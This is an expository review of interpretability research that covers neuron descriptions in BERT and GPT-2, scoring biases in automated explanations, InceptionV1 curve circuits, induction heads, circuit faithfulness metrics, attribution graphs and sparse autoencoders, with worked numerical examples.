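Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied the procedure to sentences. BERT adds a special token to the start of each text, and the researchers used that token's final-layer vector as a summary of the sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 entries a neuron.

The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song meant. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it started with a date and reported a historical event, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear and convincing description of the neuron, but the description would have depended on the dataset.

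Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples and in 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

One of the three causes the researchers proposed is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a linear classifier can usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Another is that sentences about similar things lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest in any given direction are therefore likely to be near each other and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic.

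For example, suppose a neuron's activation is the first of two coordinates. In the Quora data, questions about songs lie around (4, 3) and questions about programming around (1, 2). In Wikipedia, sentences with dates lie around (3, −5) and sentences about minerals around (0, −4). The neuron's strongest examples will be about songs in Quora and dates in Wikipedia, and the researcher can't tell from either set what the first coordinate does.

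To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a neuron's top sentences were as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference was statistically significant, but both values are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result only modestly supports the claim that the patterns come mainly from such clusters.

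The third cause was the annotators. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another reported 1.6, so annotators may have imagined some of the patterns.

Some neurons do track something that holds across datasets, but reading a neuron's ten top sentences is a poor way to find it. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often each word appeared in each fifth. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which is also far more than chance would produce.

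Random directions had patterns as often as neurons did, 82% of the time. Bau and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they rotated AlexNet's channels, but the BERT vector is from the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect individual entries to be special. Neurons in the feed-forward layers might have given a different result. People can also see a pattern in almost any cluster of similar sentences, while Network Dissection requires a match with a fixed list of labels.

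### Descriptions written by GPT-4

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 feed-forward neurons, far too many for people to describe by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, summarize the method:

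1. Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated the neuron most, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a.

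The score is

Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / (n σ_a σ_s)

where n is the number of tokens, ā and s̄ are the averages, and σ_a and σ_s are the standard deviations. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Very few descriptions scored well. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had scores of at least 0.8, but added that most were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. Lee and colleagues found an average score of 0.12 for random neurons, using the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the predictions. They also tried four simpler ways of presenting the excerpts to GPT-4, and the average stayed between 0.119 and 0.124, so the format of the examples was probably not the reason the scores were low.

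Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the average score in one layer was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. However, the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, which accounts for part of the improvement.

### How the sample flatters a description

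Huang and colleagues explain that the scores came from ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Bills's group had good reason to use this mixture, since a typical neuron is inactive on most text and a small random sample might contain no activation to predict. But the mixture also hides many errors.

Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 excerpts. In 20 of them it activates at 10 on a day of the week, and in the other 80 it activates at 5 on the name of a city. The strongest examples shown to GPT-4 all contain days of the week, so it describes the neuron as responding to days of the week. The five top excerpts used for scoring also contain days, and the chance that at least one of the five random ones contains a city is about 4%. The description will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although it misses 80% of the excerpts that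 activate the neuron.

Across all 10,000 excerpts, with one number per excerpt, the correlation would be 0.71. This is lower but still respectable, because correlation weights strong activations more heavily than weak ones.

The sample also hides descriptions that are too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the mistake almost never affects the score.

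To find such errors, they tested 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. They also searched a corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the inputs that fit a description activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the inputs that activated a neuron fit its description (recall). A neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

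This test is stricter than correlation because any activation above zero counts. Some of the missed inputs may have activated the neuron so weakly that most researchers would ignore them. Weak activations don't explain the low precision, though, because more than a third of the inputs that should have activated a neuron did not activate it at all.

### Scoring the whole range

Researchers had to change very little to move the procedure from photographs to text, where it became the default. Neuronpedia originally generated its descriptions in the same way as Bills and colleagues, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025). The procedure has the same selection bias on text. A newer method, MaxAct\*, shows the describing model 15 examples sampled from a unit's 1,000 strongest activations, which gives more variety than the top five but still leaves out all weaker activations.

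Vision researchers had often used a similarly biased test, in which people judge whether a description fits a unit's strongest images. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures only recall. In its example, a unit responds to pets, and the dataset has pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits all three pictures that activate the unit, so it gets a recall of 1, the same as "pet". Precision has the opposite fault, because "dog" gets the same precision as "pet", also 1. IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

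They turned this idea into two checks, inspired by the randomization tests for saliency maps. One randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 measures they tested on vision and language models, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed when it was calculated on a mixture of top and random examples.

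Network Dissection (2017) therefore used a sounder measure than the one that became standard for language models six years later. Its measure still has some of the bias, since it treats all activations below a channel's top 0.5% as inactive. It also requires people to label every pixel, and no comparable set of labels exists for everything a passage of text might express.

A cheaper option is to have a language model write new texts that fit the description and count how many activate the unit. This can reveal descriptions that are too broad, but only if the texts are varied enough. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of the description "stop". The model might write only sentences with "don't stop", so the test wouldn't show how the unit responds to "won't stop".

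*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) returns to human raters but asks them about inputs from the whole activation range, and scores a description by its correlation with the activations. On image models, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that checks each proposed description against the neuron's responses. Its descriptions beat those of earlier methods on a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

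Even a description that correctly predicts every activation may not explain what the unit does for the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might help to count sentences. Bills and colleagues had a second score for this, which replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how far the model's output changes:

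1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the neuron's average activation)

A score of 1 means the predictions can replace the real activations without changing the output, and a score of 0 means they do no better than a constant. Calculating this score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Huang and colleagues found less support for GPT-4's descriptions when they intervened on neurons. In prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced the activations of groups of neurons with those from the same prompt about 2000. If the neurons encode the year, the model should now answer "2001". Neurons picked using GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as random neurons on most tasks, with a small advantage for numbers. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words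 did far better. The comparison favours the correlated neurons, because the researchers selected them using the test inputs, but it still shows that useful neurons existed and that the descriptions failed to identify them.

They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way. A failed intervention on one neuron may therefore mean that the model spreads the concept over hundreds of neurons, even if the description of what activates this one is correct. *FADE* (2025) measures both what activates a unit and how the unit affects the output, so researchers can tell a wrong description from a correct description of a unit that has little effect.

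## Circuits, from image classifiers to transformers

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Curve Detectors* that the InceptionV1 neuron 3b:379 detects curves, based partly on the weights between it and the previous layer. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, which contain curves, so someone who looked only at those photographs might call it a clock detector. Researchers who study circuits explain a unit through its connections to other units. They work out which earlier units activate it and which later units use its output, so they also learn something about what it does for the model.

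### Three claims

Olah and colleagues based this line of research on three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form across models and tasks (universality).

In practice, Olah and colleagues often treated a single neuron as a feature, and many of their circuits had fewer than a dozen features. They compared their claims about features and circuits to three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues preferred to make strong claims that somebody could refute. Circuits suited this approach because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they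 edit its weights.

The claims about features and circuits depend more on each other than on universality. Circuits in InceptionV1 could be real even if no other network had them. But if a network had no meaningful features, a person could not name anything its weights connect.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

Layer 3b of InceptionV1 contains a family of ten curve detectors. Each responds to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata's group chose them because they are a modest step beyond edge detectors, whose existence almost everyone accepts, and because artificial curves are easy to draw. They are also a few layers from the pixels, so a researcher can follow every connection back to the input.

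Feature visualization produced curves for these neurons, even with the extra term that rewards differences between the pictures. Neurons are usually described from the images that activate them most strongly, but the researchers also looked at real images from a neuron's whole range of activations. Neuron 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and unrelated images. The images that activated the neuron strongly were almost all curves, while those that activated it weakly were much more mixed.

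Most of the neuron's activations are weak, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that produced them. How much these images matter depends on how activations are counted. The researchers weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, so an activation of 100 in 1% of cases counts as much as one of 10 in 10% of cases. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average output.

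Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Cammarata had trouble seeing faint curves after looking at hundreds of strong ones, and pictures of what had activated the neuron often showed curves he had missed. These pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the program draws them from the features of the previous layer, some of which are themselves curve detectors.

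Drawings gave the researchers more control. Some simple curves activated a detector 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated it less, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner. The drawings also exposed a weakness, as changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

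The family of curve detectors also has gaps. No neuron responds well between some neighbouring orientations, although a few neurons that respond to two orientations partly make up for this. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors, some of them in the gaps. These features are directions that no single neuron represents, which supports the first claim as Olah and colleagues worded it. They also show that a researcher who inspects only neurons will miss features, even in the best-studied part of the network.

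### Reading the weights

A curve detector in layer 3b gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in layer 3a. When a 3a detector and a 3b detector have similar orientations, the large positive weights in the 5 by 5 grid connecting them form a curve. The 3b detector thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one.

Here is a simplified grid with invented numbers, in which the last three rows are all zeros:

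| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Row 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If the earlier detector has an activation of 2 at the five positions with positive weights, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 to the later neuron. If it has the same activation along the entire first row, as it might for a flatter shape, it contributes (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so a line that bends the other way lowers the total.

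The real weights also rotate with the orientation of the detector, so turning the whole pattern of weights roughly produces the next detector in the family. A researcher who understands one detector therefore understands most of the others, which makes the circuit much simpler than one would expect from the number of weights.

This reading is approximate. InceptionV1 compresses the channels with 1 by 1 filters, applies a ReLU, and then applies the larger filters. The researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU. They also left out many small weights whose role they did not understand.

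In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of how InceptionV1 detects curves by setting the weights of a small network by hand to follow the algorithm they had found. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, its neurons responded much as InceptionV1's curve detectors do. This is strong evidence that the algorithm is enough to produce a curve detector. But the drawings contain little besides curves, so the test can't rule out that the small weights they ignored do something else on photographs.

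Other circuits in InceptionV1 are more elaborate. One processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately over several layers. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. In another circuit, a car detector gets positive input from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This observation helped lead Olah and colleagues to propose superposition.

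These results support the claims about features and circuits, at least for parts of one network. The evidence for universality was much weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on photographs of places. They had also seen detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse patterns in several networks. But by their own account, they had not done the work needed to establish that circuits recur, which was to find the same features over several layers of several models and show that similar weights connect them.

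The work was also slow, and the researchers spent months on ten curve-detector neurons that they had expected to take a week. They add that the basic function of most neuron families is obvious at a glance, so they spent most of that time proving what the neurons do and working out the details.

### Beginning again without feed-forward layers

The same approach needs units whose meaning is clear, and researchers found few in language models. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting feed-forward neurons, except about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. Attention heads were a separate obstacle because InceptionV1 has nothing that works like them.

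"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studied transformers with no feed-forward layers and at most two layers of attention. This is a drastic simplification, because the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. But people know what the tokens at both ends of the network mean, and if the steps in between are simple enough, researchers can multiply their matrices together to get weights that connect input tokens directly to output tokens.

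With no attention layers at all, this takes one line. Let W_E be the embedding matrix, W_U the unembedding and t a vector that marks the current token. The scores for the next token are

W_U W_E t

A model like this can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Larger transformers also contain this direct path.

An attention layer adds one term for each head, and each head has two parts that can be studied separately. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head takes information from. It gives every pair of a current token d and an earlier token s a matching score:

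dᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E s

The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head does with the information. If the head puts all its weight on token s, it adds this to the scores for the next token:

W_U W_OV W_E s

W_QK and W_OV are the head's own weights. These formulas leave out position and some minor steps.

In a one-layer model, a researcher can read a head's behavior from its weights, without running the model on any text. The large entries of the two matrices give patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current one and the one whose probability rises. The matrices also explain why one head, which raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", mistakenly makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely too. Its OV circuit depends only on the earlier token, "keep", so it has to raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both cases.

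Most heads in these models copy, meaning that when they attend to a token, they raise the probability that the same token comes next. By one summary of the OV weights, 10 of 12 heads did this. The full OV matrix for each head is hard to study because it has an entry for every pair of tokens, which comes to 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, where they know how a query works but nobody could keep the contents in mind.

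### An induction head on a repeated sequence

In a two-layer transformer, an attention head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that small models use this mainly to form induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

Take the random sequence "pond brick seven lamp pond". No rule of English says what comes next, but if the sequence is repeating, it should be "brick". The model gets there as follows:

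1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at "brick" now also contains the information that "pond" came before. At "seven" it contains "brick", and so on.
2. At the second "pond", the induction head's query represents "pond". Its keys represent the preceding tokens that step 1 copied, so the best match is at "brick".
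3. The head attends to "brick", and its OV circuit raises the score of the attended token.

To put invented numbers on this, let the matching score be 6 at "brick" and 0 at the other four positions. The weight on "brick" is then

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4) = 0.99

If full attention to a token raises that token's score by 12, "brick" gets about 11.9. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and all other scores near 0, the probability of "brick" rises from 0.002% to about 74%.

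A one-layer model can't do this, because each key contains information only about its own token, not the one before. It can copy "brick" only if it learned in training that "brick" is a plausible word after "pond".

Elhage and colleagues tested their account on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the right positions, although the models had never trained on such text. The weights also supported the account. In all the induction heads, the OV circuit copied tokens, and the QK circuit matched equal tokens once the path through the first-layer head was included. Chris Olah later reported a bug in the code behind one diagram. The corrected version kept the central connection but showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the three steps above are the simplest version of what happens in that model.

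This circuit is the closest counterpart in a language model to the curve detectors, since the researchers derived its behavior from the weights and confirmed it on artificial inputs. It supports the claim about circuits but is much weaker support for the claim about features. Its parts are tokens and whole attention heads, and the researchers had removed the layers where they most expected to find individual features.

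The example also shows how attention weights can mislead. The first-layer head attends to the previous token, so someone who looked only at that head might think it helped predict common word pairs. Its real use becomes clear only from the second layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradients would also assign little importance to the earlier "pond", because the head's attention is already almost all on one position.

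### What induction heads do in larger models

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its context. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the average loss at the 50th token of a text and at the 500th. The loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. A difference of 0.4 means this probability is about 1.5 times as high, as a geometric average, at the 500th token as at the 50th.

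"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studies 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights. Reading the weights of the large models was impractical, so the paper defines an induction head by its behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raise that token's score.

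In models with at least two layers, in-context learning appeared suddenly. Its score was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model was much better after this period than before it at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

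#### Small models

The evidence is best for small models without feed-forward layers. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from a trained model, nearly all its in-context learning disappeared. They also changed the architecture so that a head no longer needed help from an earlier layer. Each key became a mixture of the keys for the current and the previous token:

k′_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

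where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. One-layer models, which normally never develop much in-context learning, now did. In models with two or more layers it appeared earlier than before. If induction heads had merely formed at the same time as some unrelated mechanism, there would be little reason for this change to affect both.

Removing heads from small models with feed-forward layers gave similar results, but these results are harder to interpret. A feed-forward layer may depend on a head's output, so removing the head can do more or less damage than its own contribution would suggest. Even without feed-forward layers, if two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may do little damage, which can make both look unimportant.

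#### Large models

Olsson and colleagues did not remove attention heads from their largest models, so their case for those models rests on timing, examples and analogy with small models. The timing is imprecise because they saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training. Two changes that fall between the same pair of snapshots could be thousands of training steps apart.

In the 40-layer model, some heads met the definition on random tokens and also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language when the model read the same sentence in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. On such problems, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. These heads show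 that the mechanism could support more than literal copying, but a few examples can't show how much of the model's in-context learning depends on it.

The researchers graded their own evidence:

| Induction heads account for | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
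| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating for the last entry seems generous. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that the sudden change might be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then be one result among several, and a large model has room for many combinations that a small one doesn't. The steady score of 0.4 is not conclusive either. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so predictions at the 500th must also improve to keep the difference constant, and the model may use new mechanisms to improve them.

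Induction heads were the best evidence for universality that circuits research on language models had produced. They formed in every model with more than one layer, and other groups reproduced the general results. But the circuit that produces their shared behavior can differ between models. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that in GPT-2, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends one position further on. The models they trained can't do this because they don't store positions in the residual stream.

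### The indirect-object circuit and its score

Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a complete circuit in GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. They gave it sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

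In outline, the circuit finds the name that occurs twice and avoids it. At the second "John", some heads, including induction heads, detect that the name has appeared before. Other heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a last group, the name movers, away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy it. The full circuit has 26 heads.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that had different names. The remaining heads kept 87% of the original difference between the two scores. This percentage, called a faithfulness score, measures how much of a model's behavior a circuit reproduces by itself.

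When the researchers removed the circuit's main name mover heads, backup heads took over and the model did almost as well as before. Removing a head is therefore an unreliable way to find out whether a model uses it, as Olsson and colleagues had suspected. Some heads in the circuit made the correct answer less likely.

The result extends the claim about circuits to a behavior of a real language model, and the circuit's induction heads are some evidence for universality. But the circuit explains only one kind of sentence. In a 2023 comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues, Olah noted that Wang's group had analysed the circuit only on a narrow range of text. The same heads may do other things on other text, just as neuron 221 in BERT seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset.

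*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model. They can replace an activation with zero, an average or its value from another prompt. They can do this to whole heads or to single connections between heads, at every token or only some.

An invented example shows how much the replacement can matter. A researcher measures only the score of "Mary". The heads in her circuit add 3 to it. A head outside the circuit adds 2 to the score of every name whenever the next word should be a name, so the full model's score for "Mary" is 5. If she replaces the outside head's output with zero, the circuit recovers 60% of the full model's score. If she uses the head's average output over similar sentences, the head still adds 2 and the circuit recovers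 100%. If she uses its average over ordinary text, where the next word is seldom a name, the head adds only 0.2 and the circuit recovers 64%.

None of these figures is a mistake, because the procedures test different things. Replacing the removed activations with their average over similar sentences tests whether the circuit can choose between names, while replacing them with zero also tests whether it can detect that a name should come next. But "87% faithful" means little without a description of the procedure, and circuits scored by different procedures can't be ranked. The hand-written curve detectors did not have this problem, because Cammarata's group compared activations directly, without removing anything.

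### Attribution graphs

Both language-model circuits above consist mainly of attention heads. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic returned the feed-forward layers to the analysis. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, it computes a large set of features from the residual stream, only a few of which are active at a time. The active features in one layer help reconstruct the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. Substituting these reconstructions for the real outputs gives a replacement model, whose units are features that people may be able to name.

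The replacement model built with the best transcoder for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore add error terms, which are the differences between the real outputs and the reconstructed ones. They also fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The result gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the error terms are unexplained parts of the computation.

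With attention fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to an activation times a weight. Cammarata's group used the same calculation to find out why a clock excites a curve detector. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 from a feature for Texas, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from one for capitals and 0.3 from error terms, for a total of 3.5. An attribution graph shows the features as points and these contributions as arrows, after a program has removed the least important ones.

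Lindsey and colleagues found such a path through Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the Texas features in the original model with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This test matters because a graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the right answer by a different route from the original.

The researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs capture only part of what the model does. The published cases come from the successes, so they show what the method can find but not what a user should expect on a new prompt. The researchers also judged what counted as satisfying. Still, few earlier methods came with any estimate of how often they fail.

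Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph of the "pond brick" example could show that information from "brick" reached the end of the sequence, but not why the induction head attended to "brick", which is the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) addresses this by breaking a head's matching scores into contributions from pairs of features.

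The successful graphs support the general claim about features, since their features are learned directions and seldom single neurons. They support the claim about circuits only for individual prompts. The weights in a curve circuit apply to every photograph, but an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt may not hold for a differently worded question about Texas. The main study covers a single model, so it gives little support to the claim of universality.

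In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied circuit tracing to a task for which researchers already had a circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied in 2023 how GPT-2 handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. Goodfire reports that cross-layer transcoders recovered interesting structure, and considers this a validation of the method. But the structure differed in some respects from the earlier circuit, and the company suggests that sparse replacements may represent a computation differently from the model itself. Both accounts could be partly right, since they divide the model into different units, but there is no known correct description of GPT-2's computation to check them against.

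Some researchers have changed the model instead of the interpretability method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. On simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the right quotation mark, they found circuits small enough to read directly from the weights, much as people had read InceptionV1. These transformers need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach the same ability.

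## Sparse dictionaries as a replacement for neurons

Reading a circuit requires units that a person can name, and a language model's neurons seldom qualify. In the small transformer that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder replaces a layer's neurons with a much larger dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any one token. Researchers later tested sparse autoencoders on randomized networks, much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps, and several standard scores were nearly the same for random networks as for trained ones.

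### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for such mixed neurons. Suppose a layer's activation vector has only two entries, but the model has to track three features of the text: whether it is Korean, whether it is a citation and whether it is a web request. The model can give each feature its own direction, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for Korean, (−0.5, 0.87) for citations and (−0.5, −0.87) for web requests. To read a feature back, a later layer takes the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and replaces a negative result with zero.

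| Present in the text | Vector | Korean | Citation | Web request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Citation | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean and citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one feature is present. With two, both readings fall to half strength, and with all three the vector is the same as for a text that has none of them. If each feature is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 0.03% of tokens. If each is present half the time, they coincide on half of all tokens, and it would be better to drop one feature and store the other two without interference. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes the same point more generally, saying that interference between features cancels any benefit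 unless they are rare enough.

A researcher who looks only at the first entry sees 1 for Korean text and −0.5 for both citations and web requests. The entry responds to all three features but identifies only Korean text, although all three are still present as directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that when the useful features are sparse, small artificial networks can learn superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. This does not prove that superposition makes neurons in language models polysemantic. When Bricken's group tried to prevent superposition by training models with very few active neurons, in the extreme case only one at a time, the neurons still had several meanings.

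They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the example involves no superposition. After these experiments, Bricken and colleagues stopped trying to build models whose neurons each have a single meaning and looked instead for directions with a single meaning in ordinary models.

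### From the visual cortex to the sparse autoencoder

The method they used goes back to research on animal vision. As Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that sparse coding could explain what simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Sparse coding describes each input as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

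x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

For a small patch of a photograph, x is the list of pixel values, each d_i is a pattern of the same size, and nearly all the coefficients a_i are zero. A program learns the patterns from many photographs. The patterns Olshausen and Field obtained resembled those that excite simple cells.

A dictionary usually has more patterns than x has entries, so even when all the patterns are known, there are more unknown coefficients than equations. Requiring most coefficients to be zero can still single out one solution, but finding it exactly is computationally very hard. Classic methods search for an approximate solution separately for each input.

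A sparse autoencoder learns to estimate the coefficients in one step. It is a small network with an encoder, which computes the activation of each latent, and a decoder, which adds the latents' directions back together:

f_i = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)_i

x̂ = b_d + Σ f_i d_i

Here x is an activation vector from the language model, x̂ is the reconstruction, W_e is the encoder's weight matrix, and b_d and b_e are learned constants. The directions d_i are the columns of the decoder's matrix. Training minimizes

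‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes total latent activation, which pushes most latents to zero.

Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions from the example, x is (2, 0) and λ is 0.1. If the Korean latent has an activation of 2, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.2. An activation of 1.95 gives a slightly lower loss of 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975. The penalty thus makes the autoencoder underestimate the activations of features it has correctly identified. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations for each input, setting the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

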